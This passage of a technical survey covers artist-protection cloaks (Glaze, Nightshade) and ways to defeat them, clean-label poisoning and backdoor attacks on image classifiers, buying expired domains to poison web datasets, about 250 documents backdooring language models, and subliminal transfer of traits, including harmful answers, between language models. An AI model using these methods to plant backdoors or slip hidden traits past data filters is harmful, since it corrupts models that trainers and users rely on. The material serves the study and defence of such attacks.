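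A larger budget hardly helped, with 95.9% at 0.1 and 96.1% at 0.2.

The fourth row is surprising because, in the experiments with classifiers, a small share of clean images was enough to train a good model. The difference may be partly due to the task, since a generator that learns from true and false examples of a style can produce images that mix the two. It is probably also partly due to the rating, because participants counted protection as successful when the imitation was simply a bad picture, and several countermeasures degraded the pictures. The countermeasures in the table were also the researchers' own, and an imitator who combines the same techniques more skilfully might do better.

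### How Nightshade corrupts a concept

Glaze works against somebody who fine-tunes a model on one artist. Nightshade, from the same group, works against a company that scrapes the web to train a general model. The person who prepares a Nightshade picture chooses a concept to damage, say "dog", and an unrelated concept to put in its place, say "cat". They start from an ordinary photograph of a dog whose caption mentions a dog, and have the generator itself produce a picture of a cat. Then the program searches for a small change that moves the encoding of the dog photograph towards that of the cat picture:

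$$\min_{\delta}\; \left\|\Phi(x_{\text{dog}}+\delta) - \Phi(x_{\text{cat}})\right\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{LPIPS}(x_{\text{dog}}+\delta,\; x_{\text{dog}}) \le p$$

A person checking the file sees a dog with a matching caption, so this is clean-label poisoning in the sense used for classifiers. But the denoiser receives the word "dog" with something close to the encoding of a cat. After training on enough of these pairs, the model starts to produce cats when prompted for a dog.

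Nightshade's objective differs from Glaze's only in its target. Glaze moves an image's encoding towards the same scene in another style, so the imitator still gets the right objects, whereas Nightshade moves it towards a different object. Nightshade can also harm every user of the model, not just the imitator, by corrupting what the model generates for prompts such as "dog".

The Nightshade paper reported that fewer than 100 poisoned pictures were enough to corrupt one concept in SDXL, a later and larger version of Stable Diffusion. So few can work against training sets of billions of pictures because the poison competes only with clean pictures of the same concept, and most concepts appear in few captions. The optimised perturbation also helps, because every poisoned picture pushes the model in the same direction. The effect spread to related words, so that poison aimed at "dog" also affected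 "puppy" and "wolf". Poisoning many concepts at once broke the model's general ability to generate images.

The figure of 100 comes from the designers' own training runs and is not a constant. A company that trains on far more clean dog pictures would probably need to collect far more poisoned ones before its model's images of dogs changed. Rare concepts, such as the name of a minor fantasy creature, should be the easiest to damage.

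### Copying a style from protected pictures

*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough test of the cloaks, and it came from outside the group. It examined Glaze and two other tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. Mist also perturbs a picture's encoding. Anti-DreamBooth raises the denoiser's prediction error, and its makers designed it to stop people from generating fake pictures of a person. Hönig and colleagues assumed that the artist had protected every picture online, which is the best case for the artist.

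The researchers chose ten artists, five historical and five contemporary. For each artist, they fine-tuned one copy of Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 protected pictures and another on the same pictures without protection. Both models generated pictures in the artist's style from the same ten prompts. Five crowd workers compared each pair of pictures, once for quality and once for closeness to the artist's style. The success rate is the share of votes for the picture from the model trained on protected art. This rate should be about 50% if protection has no effect and near 0% if it works perfectly.

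The imitator either trained on the protected pictures as they were or processed them first. Hönig and colleagues used four kinds of processing:

- They added a little random noise.
- They ran diffusion purification with a newer purifier than earlier evaluations had used.
- They improved an older removal method, IMPRESS, that looks inside the generator.
- They added noise and then ran an upscaler, a diffusion model that enlarges pictures and fills in missing detail. They call this noisy upscaling.

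The table gives the success rate averaged over artists and over the two questions.

| Imitator's method | Glaze 1.1.1 | Mist | Anti-DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No processing | 26.5% | 14.2% | 16.7% |
| Random noise | 32.5% | 28.2% | 25.9% |
| Improved IMPRESS | 31.6% | 34.5% | 30.4% |
| Diffusion purification | 34.8% | 36.6% | 28.8% |
| Noisy upscaling | 40.5% | 43.5% | 44.5% |
| Best of the four for each prompt | 53.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |

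Noisy upscaling removes most of the protection from all three tools. It requires no access to the generator's internals, so an imitator could also use it with a commercial service that fine-tunes models on customers' pictures. Shan and colleagues had tested a similar method, compression followed by upscaling, and found that it failed. According to Hönig and colleagues, it failed because the upscaler, which was trained to deal with random noise, magnifies the marks that compression leaves.

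They conclude that all the protections are easy to bypass. The averages support this, with two qualifications. First, a success rate of 40.5% is still below 50%, and with 500 votes per question the gap is probably real, so a little of Glaze's effect probably survives. Second, the last row overstates the imitator's success, because it takes the best of four attempts, as judged by the voters, and compares it with a single attempt on unprotected art. Four methods that were each as good as the baseline would score well above 50% on this measure, because the best of several uncertain votes is often a lucky one. An imitator can try four methods and keep the best picture, but so can one who works from unprotected art.

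Glaze was also much weaker than its makers had reported against imitators who did nothing to remove it. In Shan and colleagues' survey, imitation failed in about 4% of cases without a cloak and succeeded in about 6% of cases with one. An imitation made from cloaked art can beat one made from uncloaked art only if the first succeeds or the second fails, so it should have won at most 10% of the comparisons in Hönig and colleagues' test. It won 26.5%. Hönig and colleagues think the difference comes from the fine-tuning script, which artists can't control. They used a standard public script, while the one they received from the Glaze team produced worse imitations even from unprotected art, possibly because it used an older version of Stable Diffusion.

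Artists might notice flaws that crowd workers miss. Hönig and colleagues tried to recruit artists, but most were reluctant to join a study that exposed weaknesses in tools they relied on. The few who looked at imitations of their own work agreed that the methods succeeded. Most buyers of illustrations are not artists, so the crowd workers' view matters for an artist's income.

Protection varied a lot between artists. For one contemporary artist protected with Glaze, noisy upscaling scored 12% on quality and 30% on style, and for another it scored 54% and 58%. The artists who seemed best protected tended to be those whose style the model copied badly even from unprotected pictures. *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (2026) reports that the same setting also protects individual artworks to very different degrees, and that the differences persist when the researchers change the random seed,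 the fine-tuning settings or the other pictures in the portfolio. Its method predicts how well each picture will be protected before the artist posts it, chooses a perturbation strength to match, and warns the artist when no available setting is likely to be enough. This addresses an objection by Hönig and colleagues that artists have no way to check how vulnerable they are. The warning does not itself protect the picture, and the paper leaves open which methods could resist strong purification such as noisy upscaling.

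### The Glaze team's reply

Hönig and colleagues sent their results to the Glaze team before publishing. In a note on the Glaze website, the team confirmed that noisy upscaling had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0, which came out after the user study. Hönig and colleagues tested version 2.0 on one artist with a cartoon style. It changed the pictures more visibly than version 1 did, but noisy upscaling still gave almost perfect imitations.

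The Glaze team's main technical objection is that noisy upscaling destroys some of the detail an imitator wants to copy. The noise wipes out many of the original pixels, and the upscaler replaces them with guesses. The guesses are usually right for pictures with flat colours, but the team says that in textured paintings, faces and high-contrast work, the artist's detail disappears along with the cloak. This is plausible and fits the differences between artists, although the team later added that the attackers' own code produced better pictures than the team's reimplementation had.

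The Glaze team responded with version 2.1, which included what it called short-term tweaks against noisy upscaling. Hönig and colleagues accept that this version protects against the specific attacks they describe, but add that pictures protected with earlier versions remain exposed and that the next attack can take version 2.1 into account. Glaze's *Protecting Artists from Generative AI* lists 2.2 as the current Windows release and advertises support for newer graphics cards.

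The two groups also disagree about whether an imperfect tool does harm. Hönig and colleagues repeat the timing argument that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues made about face cloaks, and warn that a "false sense of security" may lead artists to post work they would otherwise have kept offline. The Glaze team replies that virus scanners, firewalls and spam filters are imperfect too, and that people update them as attacks appear. It says artists understand this and will cloak their pictures again when necessary.

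The comparison with virus scanners holds only in part, because an updated cloak protects new work but not copies that people have already downloaded. Shan and colleagues surveyed artists and found that over 40% of those with work online expected to add more than a quarter of their current total each year. More than 81% said their style had changed over their careers, and half of those were less worried about theft of their older styles. Protection that lasts two years therefore has some value for an illustrator whose style keeps changing, but very little for one with a settled style and a large archive.

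Whether Glaze leaves an artist worse off depends mostly on what she would do without it. About 53% of the surveyed artists who post work online had removed some of it or expected to, and 55% of those thought that doing so would significantly hurt their careers. An artist who has to post anyway loses only some picture quality and a few minutes of computing time by using Glaze, but one who would have stayed offline and posts because she believes Glaze is secure may lose a great deal. The Glaze website states that the tool is not a permanent solution.

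The Glaze website also says that Glaze works less well, or not at all, for styles that base models have already learned, such as Van Gogh's and impressionism. This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 user study, in which ratings of protection were 93.3% for historical artists and 94.3% for living ones. The website refers to newer base models such as SDXL and SD3, which may have learned these styles better than the 2023 models did.

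### LightShed

Noisy upscaling treats every picture the same way, protected or not. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi et al., USENIX Security 2025) introduced a tool that recognises protected pictures, then estimates and removes the perturbation in each one.

Anyone can download Glaze and Nightshade, run them on ordinary pictures, and collect pairs of pictures from before and after protection. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) describes how LightShed learns from such pairs. LightShed trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then builds an output from the compressed version, to output only the perturbation. Subtracting this output from a protected picture gives an estimate of the original. The Glaze team keeps its program's code secret to make attacks harder, but this kind of method needs only the pictures the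 program produces.

The same network detects whether a picture is protected. It should output almost nothing for a clean picture and a distinct pattern for a protected one. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), LightShed tells the two apart by the entropy of the output, which measures how varied its values are. The paper takes LightShed's success as a sign that existing tools produce regular perturbations drawn from a small part of all the possible ones.

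In tests, LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and raised no false alarms on clean ones, although what such rates mean for a real collection depends on how many of its pictures are poisoned. Shan and colleagues had much less success finding Glaze pictures with an outlier detector, which looks for pictures that differ from an artist's known originals. Fewer than 65% of the pictures it flagged were really cloaked, and it found fewer than 53% of the cloaked ones. That detector had not been trained on cloaked pictures, whereas LightShed had been trained on thousands of examples of the tool's output or could have generated them at will.

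Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed then removed the perturbations effectively and that it also works on Glaze. They say it generalises across perturbation techniques, so a single trained model recognises pictures altered by different tools, which matters to a company whose scraped pictures carry a mixture of protections. However, the 99.98% figure is for Nightshade, and the claim about other tools concerns recognition. Restoring a picture that an unfamiliar tool has altered is harder, because the network has to reproduce the perturbation as well as detect it.

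A toolmaker could try to stop this kind of attack by restricting access to the program, so that attackers cannot make pairs. But that would also keep out most artists, and it would not stop attacks that need no pairs. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* argues that ready-made image-editing models can defeat the protection without any training on protected examples.

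Another option is to make the perturbations less regular, and *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* sets out to explore such designs. According to Fast Company Middle East, the perturbations would have to be far more random to block LightShed, and at some point the randomness would spoil the picture for people. Foerster told the magazine that her team had considered stronger perturbations but could not guarantee that nobody would find another way to break them.

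### Does protection only need to raise the cost?

Supporters of these tools can accept most of this evidence and still defend them. Their claim is that the tools need only make unauthorised training more expensive. For Nightshade, the argument runs as follows:

1. Opt-out lists and notices that forbid scraping depend on the trainer's goodwill, and a trainer can ignore them without anyone finding out.
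2. A trainer who ignores them may collect poisoned pictures.
3. A small number of poisoned pictures can damage a concept, and the damage is costly to find and repair.
4. Scraping therefore carries a cost that licensed pictures do not, and some trainers will pay for pictures or leave artists alone.

LightShed weakens the third step. Suppose, for illustration, that licensing a picture costs one dollar and screening one for poison costs a hundredth of a cent. Poison then makes scraping slightly more expensive, but licensing still costs 10,000 times as much as screening. Poison deters scraping only if detectors fail often or the damage is so severe that a company will not risk the few poisoned pictures that get through. A perturbation that no existing detector catches would restore the third step until somebody builds a better detector.

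Nightshade can still protect artists even if it is easy to detect. A company that discards pictures that look poisoned is doing what the artist wanted, since her pictures do not end up in the model. For a company with billions of pictures, discarding a few million is also easier than cleaning them and checking the result. In that case Nightshade works like an opt-out notice with a penalty for ignoring it. The artist loses only if the trainer cleans the pictures and uses them. LightShed shows that this is possible, but a trainer would do it only for pictures that are worth the trouble, which may include the distinctive work that artists most want to protect.

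Glaze is meant to stop a different opponent, someone who wants to copy one illustrator. That person needs only about 20 pictures, and extra processing takes little effort. Experiments by Hönig and colleagues still suggest some deterrence against imitators who do no processing. In that case, voters preferred the picture made from protected art only 14% to 27% of the time. This deterrence would end if the makers of fine-tuning software built purification into it, because careless imitators would then remove the cloaks without knowing about them.

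Each artist spends time protecting pictures and accepts some loss of quality, while any deterrent effect on scrapers benefits all artists, including those who do nothing. Deterrence through Nightshade therefore depends on many people taking part, or on a smaller group concentrating on rare concepts. Glaze alone had more than 2.3 million downloads by March 2024, according to VentureBeat, which suggests wide interest. But the number of downloads doesn't show how many people use the tools or how many pictures they have protected, and a company deciding whether to scrape needs to know how much of what it collects is poisoned.

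Deterrence also depends on whether the perturbations affect models that companies sell. In 2023 Shan and colleagues tested Glaze on scenario.gg, a commercial service that trained a generator on pictures uploaded by its customers. They did not know which model or fine-tuning method the service used. They uploaded work by 4 living and 19 historical artists. Artists rated protection as successful in about 7% of cases without cloaks and about 92% with them. A cloak computed on Stable Diffusion can therefore affect a commercial product whose workings the artist does not know. But the researchers supplied all the training pictures, nobody tried to remove the cloaks, and the test covered only Glaze. Nightshade would have to work on general models trained on scraped pictures, where the company mixes in a vast number of clean pictures and can filter the data before training.

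## Poisoned images hidden in shared datasets

An outsider who adds a small number of poisoned images to a shared dataset can do little to reduce a model's overall accuracy. A network still learned to classify CIFAR-10 well when 80% of its training images carried error-minimising noise, and an outsider rarely controls even 1% of a dataset. But a few hundred poisoned images can change how the model classifies one particular image, or every image that carries a trigger.

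The attacker changes only the images, so every label can stay correct. How well such an attack transfers to other networks should depend on what the perturbation does. If it adds natural non-robust features, it should also affect other networks trained on similar data, especially those of similar design. If it adds a pattern that natural images lack, any network that can detect the pattern should learn it. If it exploits a fault in the network the attacker used to compute it, it should fail when the victim trains a new network.

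### Feature collision

In feature collision, the attacker first picks a target, an image that the model will meet after training and that the attacker cannot alter. Suppose the target is a photograph of an aeroplane and the attacker wants the model to call it a frog. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, start from an ordinary frog photograph and look for a picture that still resembles it but has nearly the same features as the aeroplane:

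$$p = \arg\min_x\; \|f(x) - f(t)\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|x - b\|_2^2$$

f gives the outputs of the network's second-to-last layer, t is the target, b is the frog photograph, and β sets how closely the poison p must resemble b. An annotator labels p "frog". A network that learns to classify p as a frog will tend to classify anything with the same features as a frog, including the aeroplane.

Poisoned images work best when the victim downloads a pretrained network, freezes every layer but the last and retrains the last one. Shafahi and colleagues tested the attack on a classifier that distinguishes dogs from fish, using 1,800 clean training images. They ran it 1,099 times, each time targeting a different test image, and a single poisoned image made the classifier mislabel the target every time. Accuracy on the other test images fell from 99.5% by an average of 0.2 percentage points. The attack did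 just as well with a perturbation budget of 2/255.

The perfect score was partly due to the set-up. The last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 images to fit, so it could fit all of them, even one oddly placed in feature space. The other layers were frozen, so the poison's features stayed close to the target's throughout training.

A single poison failed when the victim retrained every layer of a small CIFAR-10 network. The early layers changed until the poison had frog features again, and the target aeroplane stayed grouped with the other aeroplanes. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the poison exploits imperfections in those layers, which further training corrects, as would be expected of a weakness specific to one model.

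The attack worked better with 50 poisons that each had a faint copy of the target overlaid. It succeeded about 60% of the time in making birds pass as dogs, and 70% of the time on the aeroplanes that the network was least sure of. But the overlay can change pixel values by dozens of levels and adds visible content from the target, so this result is weak evidence about non-robust features.

Another difficulty is that a poison and a target with similar features in one network may have very different features in another. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) addresses this by surrounding the target with several poisons in feature space, so that the target's features are a weighted average of theirs. If a linear last layer classifies every poison as "frog", it must classify the target as "frog" too. The poisons no longer have to match the target exactly, but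 the target's features must still be a weighted average of theirs in the victim's network.

### Gradient matching

An attacker who controlled the labels could simply add the target to the training set with the wrong label. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, imitate the effect of doing so. They perturb correctly labelled images so that training on them moves the parameters in nearly the same direction as training on the mislabelled target would:

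$$\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; 1 - \frac{\langle g_t,\, g_p\rangle}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_p\|} \quad \text{where} \quad g_t = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x^t, y^{\text{adv}}), \quad g_p = \sum_i \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i)$$

The target is xᵗ, and yᵃᵈᵛ is the wrong label the attacker wants for it. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

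Suppose a network has two parameters, and the gradient of its loss is (3, 4) on the mislabelled target and (0.8, 0.6) on the poisons. The cosine similarity between the two gradients is 0.96. A training step on the poisons with step size 0.1 changes the parameters by (−0.08, −0.06). This lowers the loss on the mislabelled target by about 3 × 0.08 + 4 × 0.06 = 0.48, which moves the network towards the wrong label for the target even though the target is not in the training data.

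Geiping and colleagues prove that if the steps are small enough and the gradients stay aligned, every step lowers the loss on the mislabelled target. The proof has to assume this alignment because the attacker arranges it for one surrogate model, and the victim's parameters take other values during training. In their measurements on a ResNet-18, the alignment stayed positive throughout training on the poisoned set but was negative on clean data.

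The attack works on networks trained from scratch. On ImageNet, with 0.05% of the training images perturbed by at most 8/255, a ResNet-18 gave the target the attacker's label 80% of the time. On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images perturbed by at most 16/255, the rate was 90%. Using the feature-collision objective in the same test gave a rate of 1.25%. Without poison, a ResNet-18 would give one particular wrong label about 0.6% of the time, since it gets about 5% of clean images wrong, spread over nine possible wrong classes. The attack success rates are rough because each comes from ten choices of target, with eight networks trained for each.

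The effect was weaker against Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service whose model the researchers could not inspect. With clearly visible perturbations of up to 32/255, the attacker's label was among the model's top five predictions in all five runs but was the top prediction in only one.

The poisons work on newly trained networks, so they do not depend on a fault in one particular surrogate. But they transfer unevenly between network designs. Poisons computed on a ResNet-18 succeeded 45% of the time on other ResNet-18s, 36% on the compact MobileNet-V2, and 8% on VGG11. When Geiping and colleagues computed them on all three designs together, the rate on VGG11 rose to 35%. This pattern is roughly what one would expect if the poisons used natural non-robust features, and adversarial poisons also weakened when transferred between VGG networks and ResNets. The evidence is indirect because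 the experiments did not measure which features the poisons carry.

### Clean-label backdoors

Feature collision and gradient matching change the model's answer for one chosen picture. A backdoor works on any picture, but the attacker has to add the trigger to it. In an ordinary backdoor attack, the attacker stamps the trigger on training pictures from many classes and relabels them all as one class, for example "bird". A person who looks at these pictures will see trucks and dogs labelled as birds.

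Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, tested an attack that stamps the trigger only on correctly labelled images, such as real birds in the bird class. Even when a quarter of a class's images carried the trigger, the attack exceeded 50% success for only one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. A network can already recognise a bird by its content, so it gains little from learning the trigger.

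To make the birds harder for a model to recognise, they applied an adversarial perturbation that left each picture looking like a bird to people, then added the trigger and kept the correct label. For half of the classes tested, 75 such images in a training set of 50,000 made the model give the attacker's label to more than half of the test images from other classes when those images carried the trigger. Fainter triggers needed about 300 images. Accuracy on images without the trigger did not change noticeably.

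Turner and colleagues also tested why the attack works. When they removed the trigger from the poisoned images, the network's loss on those images stayed high throughout training, so the network was relying on the trigger to fit them. When they poisoned every image of a class, the network misclassified all clean images of that class. In that case the poisoned images become unlearnable examples, with the trigger as the shortcut.

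Natural non-robust features seem to help as well. Turner and colleagues also made images harder to recognise by blending them with another class using an image generator, but this worked less well than adversarial perturbation. They argue that because blended images are blurry, the network learns to use the trigger only when a picture has little else in it. An adversarial perturbation adds features of a wrong class, some of them imperceptible, so the network learns to follow the trigger even against strong evidence, and classifies a clear picture of a truck as a bird when the trigger is present.

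The trigger is a planted pattern, so a backdoor should depend less on the surrogate than feature collision does. The perturbation only has to transfer well enough to make the images hard to classify. Turner and colleagues tested an attacker who used a different network architecture and a different dataset from the victim's. The attack was weaker but still clearly more effective than using the trigger alone.

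Later methods hide the trigger better. In the hidden-trigger attack, the poisoned images have the same features as pictures with the trigger, but the trigger never appears in the training set. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) uses Narcissus and three variants of Wicked Oddities as its clean-label backdoors, along with feature collision and gradient matching, on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet.

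Backdoors have also spread to vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. In their training data, the text paired with a picture acts as its label. *HalluProbe* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes two attacks that avoid obvious mismatches between image and text. ShadowCast builds stealthy image-text pairs, and CBV uses a diffusion model to generate natural-looking poisoned pictures without changing their labels. Because CBV generates whole pictures, a limit on the change to each pixel is no longer a good guide to whether people will notice.

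Guo and colleagues also found that ordinary backdoors, which change the text, leave a trace in the model's behaviour even when the trigger is absent. If the attack teaches the model to answer "dog", the model also gives that word an unusually high probability for other pictures, although their visible content normally outweighs this effect. They treat clean-label attacks separately, so it is unclear whether these attacks leave the same trace.

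### Victims who train differently

*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) reproduced four attacks under conditions close to the original ones, then changed the conditions one at a time. At first, feature collision succeeded 92% of the time, the surrounding-poisons method 88%, Turner and colleagues' backdoor 86% and the hidden-trigger backdoor 69%. When victims trained with random crops and flips, feature collision fell to 51% and the surrounding-poisons method to 19%. When the victim's network had a different design from the surrogate used to craft the poisons, feature collision, the surrounding-poisons method and the hidden-trigger backdoor all fell below 20%.

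Some of the original successes also relied on poisons that were not really clean-label. In reproductions of the original settings, feature collision made an image of a cat unrecognisable, and the surrounding-poisons method covered an image of an aeroplane in noise. Every attack became weaker when Schwarzschild and colleagues enforced a perturbation budget of 8/255.

Their benchmark uses that budget with randomly chosen targets and 100 trials per test. The table shows success rates on CIFAR-10. The last column covers victim models of three designs, trained from scratch with 1% of the images poisoned. The bullseye polytope refines the surrounding-poisons method.

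| Attack | Last layer retrained, network known to attacker | Last layer retrained, network unknown | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22.0% | 7.0% | 1.33% |
| Surrounding poisons | 33.0% | 7.0% | 0.67% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85.0% | 8.5% | 2.33% |
| Gradient matching | – | – | 26.0% |
| Backdoor of Turner and colleagues | 5.0% | 6.5% | 1.00% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10.0% | 9.5% | 2.67% |

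Feature-collision attacks lose most of their strength when the attacker does not know the victim's network, as expected if they depend on that network's particular features. The backdoors do equally badly in both columns. This fits the idea that a planted trigger depends little on the surrogate, but success rates this low are weak evidence, and some of the successes may be ordinary classifier mistakes. The benchmark also limits the trigger to 8/255 in the training images, which makes it much harder to learn than the bold patterns of the early experiments.

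Feature collision attacks sometimes succeed against models trained from scratch. On Tiny-ImageNet, one such attack, the bullseye polytope, succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 32% for gradient matching, but the victim model in that test had the same architecture as the attacker's surrogate.

Targeted poisoning can also fail because the target looks different in the real world than in the attacker's photograph. Geiping and colleagues imagine an attacker who wants a luggage scanner to pass one particular suitcase, but the scanner will not capture the suitcase from exactly the angle in the photograph. When Schwarzschild and colleagues mirrored the target image, feature collision succeeded only 7% of the time. A backdoor avoids this problem if the attacker can get the trigger into the picture.

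Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that many of the published methods pose no practical threat but that some of the recent ones should worry practitioners. A 26% success rate is poor for someone who needs a particular attack to work, but it may satisfy attackers who can try many targets, because they lose little when a poison fails and the trainer is unlikely to notice it.

Research on text models has the same weakness. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, note that many papers on data poisoning assume the attacker knows how the victim will train. They also list "persistence" as a property to measure separately from success. Persistence is how well an attack survives further training on clean data and other new conditions.

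### Getting images into a web-scale dataset

All these experiments start with the poison already in the training set. A sceptic can object that an outsider cannot know which web pages a dataset will include, and that builders of large datasets filter what they collect.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) shows how an attacker can put poisoned images into a shared dataset. Datasets such as LAION-400M are lists of web addresses with captions, and each trainer downloads the pictures from those addresses later. Some of the domains have since expired, and anyone who buys one controls what later trainers download from it. Because the list is public, an attacker knows in advance which addresses to control.

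Carlini and colleagues estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or in COYO-700M, a similar dataset, which is about 40,000 or 70,000 images. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images in each of ten datasets. Older datasets were more exposed because more of their domains had expired.

This also weakens the objection about filtering, because maintainers filter pictures when they build the list and the attacker changes a picture afterwards. Carlini and colleagues propose that maintainers publish a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short code that changes if the file changes at all, so that trainers can reject anything that differs from the original. Six of the ten datasets adopted such checks. However, the check also rejects harmless changes, as when a website resizes or re-encodes its images. It also can't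 detect a picture that was already poisoned when the maintainer first indexed it, such as one that an artist had posted with Nightshade on it.

Human inspection is a poor filter for clean-label poison. According to Han and colleagues, 48 professional annotators who inspected 16 kinds of attack missed more than 86% of the poisons that perturbed the image but left the label unchanged. An automatic filter that checks only image quality or whether the caption fits may remove poisoned and clean images at the same rate. In that case, a trainer who keeps one image in ten would reduce an attacker's 40,000 images to 4,000, but the poisoned share of the dataset would stay the same.

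The cost of inserting pictures into a dataset does not show how much harm they would do. Carlini and colleagues note that earlier attacks on uncurated datasets often needed to poison only 0.01% of the data, but in the work behind that figure the attacker could change captions as well as pictures. Someone who buys an expired domain can change only the picture. If they put a picture of a cat under the caption "dog", a trainer could catch the mismatch by checking pictures against captions. Perturbing the original dog picture keeps the caption correct, but the attack then faces all the difficulties of transfer again. Carlini and colleagues also knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset.

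### Number of poisons or share of the data

Papers usually state how much data an attacker can poison as a percentage of the training set. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether this is a sensible measure by keeping the poisoned share at 1% while varying the size of the dataset. Success rates followed no consistent trend, and which of two attacks looked stronger depended on the dataset's size.

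A percentage of the whole dataset can also make an attack sound smaller than it is. Geiping and colleagues' 0.05% of ImageNet is about 640 images, all drawn from the class whose label the attacker wants the target to receive. An ImageNet class has only about 1,300 training images, so the attacker controls about half of it. At 0.1%, the attacker controls nearly the whole class. On CIFAR-10, 1% of the dataset is 500 images, or a tenth of one class.

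Backdoor attacks on text models seem to depend more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. At every size, about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt. For the largest model, these documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text.

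One likely reason is that clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so extra clean text does not contradict what the model has learned about it. Zhao and colleagues also note that large networks can memorise poisoned examples without doing noticeably worse on ordinary ones. Targeted poisoning without a trigger, however, should require more poison as the number of clean aeroplane pictures grows, because training on each one works against classifying the target aeroplane as a frog.

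The result for text is only partly relevant to images. The poisoned documents contained gibberish that any reader would have noticed, and the planted behaviour was very simple. The result still means that an attacker's task may not get harder as datasets grow, at least for triggers. A larger dataset also draws on more sources, which gives the attacker more places to put the same few hundred items.

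### Subliminal learning

Language models can also pass on hidden information without anyone designing a perturbation. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a trait, such as a liking for owls, and asked it to write sequences of numbers. They discarded answers containing anything else and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the rest. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

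Harmful traits passed on in the same way. One of the teachers, the models that wrote the numbers, had learned to give harmful answers after training on insecure code. Its student gave such answers to about one in ten harmless questions, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations from the training data.

The effect mostly disappeared when the student started from a different model. Numbers written by a version of GPT-4.1 nano changed other copies of GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5, a model from another company. Cloud and colleagues explain this with a theorem, and a simplified version is short. Let teacher and student both start from parameters θ₀, and let the teacher's training move it by a small amount εg, so that its parameters are θ₀ + εg. On any input x, the teacher's output then differs from the original model's by about εJg, where J is the matrix of slopes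 of the outputs with respect to the parameters. If the student takes one gradient step of size η towards the teacher's output, its parameters change by

$$\Delta\theta \approx \eta\,\varepsilon\, J^{\top} J g, \quad \text{so that} \quad g \cdot \Delta\theta \approx \eta\,\varepsilon\,\|Jg\|^2 \ge 0$$

The student's step never points away from the teacher's, whatever the input. Training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers therefore also moves it towards the teacher's animal preferences. If the student starts from different parameters, the calculation no longer applies, because the same direction in parameter space has a different effect there. The argument holds only for small steps, whereas real fine-tuning takes many steps.

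Cloud and colleagues showed the same effect with a small image classifier. They trained a teacher to recognise handwritten digits and gave it a few extra, meaningless outputs. They then trained a student with the same starting parameters to copy only those extra outputs on images of random noise. The student classified more than half of real digits correctly, although it had never seen a digit or a label.

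Subliminal learning resembles the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, in which a network learned to recognise clean images by training on pictures that looked mislabelled. In both cases, the useful information is in a part of the data that people cannot interpret, so a person who filters by meaning will miss it. However, the relabelling effect transfers between architectures. In subliminal learning, the student moves towards the teacher's parameters, and the effect largely disappears when the two models do not share a starting point.

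Networks with different starting parameters can learn the same non-robust feature because it helps them predict natural data. They have no such shared reason to learn the owl signal, since nothing in ordinary text links the number sequences to owls. The signal is closer to the perturbations that Nakkiran made to fool one network but not its copies. But a new network learned nothing useful from those perturbations, while a model with the right starting parameters learns a great deal from the number sequences.

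The starting model matters for image poisoning too, because many people build on the same few public models. Feature collision barely worked against networks trained from scratch, but a single poisoned image was enough when the victim reused a frozen network that the attacker could also download. A weakness specific to one model is a larger risk when thousands of people fine-tune that model than when each trains a new one. The subliminal learning experiments don't closely match an attack on a shared dataset, because the students trained only on their teacher's outputs, whereas an attacker's images would be a small part of the data.

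## How detectable the manipulations are

Anyone who trains on shared or scraped images may want to know four things:

- whether somebody altered a particular image
- whether somebody altered a dataset, in whole or in part
- whether altered data changed the behaviour of a trained model
- whether the trainer can undo the change.

A test may detect noise in a dataset without identifying which images contain it. A trainer who compresses every file may remove the noise without learning that it was there.

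As with Nightshade, if a trainer finds and discards the manipulated images, a hidden attacker fails, but an owner who wants to keep pictures out of the model succeeds. Attackers therefore depend mostly on the trainer not finding the images, while owners mostly need the change to be hard to undo.

### One altered image in ten thousand

Suppose an attacker has altered 100 images in a collection of one million, and a detector flags 99% of altered images and 0.1% of clean ones. It flags 99 altered images and about 1,000 clean ones, so only about 9% of the flagged images are altered. The share is this low because the collection has 9,999 clean images for every altered one.

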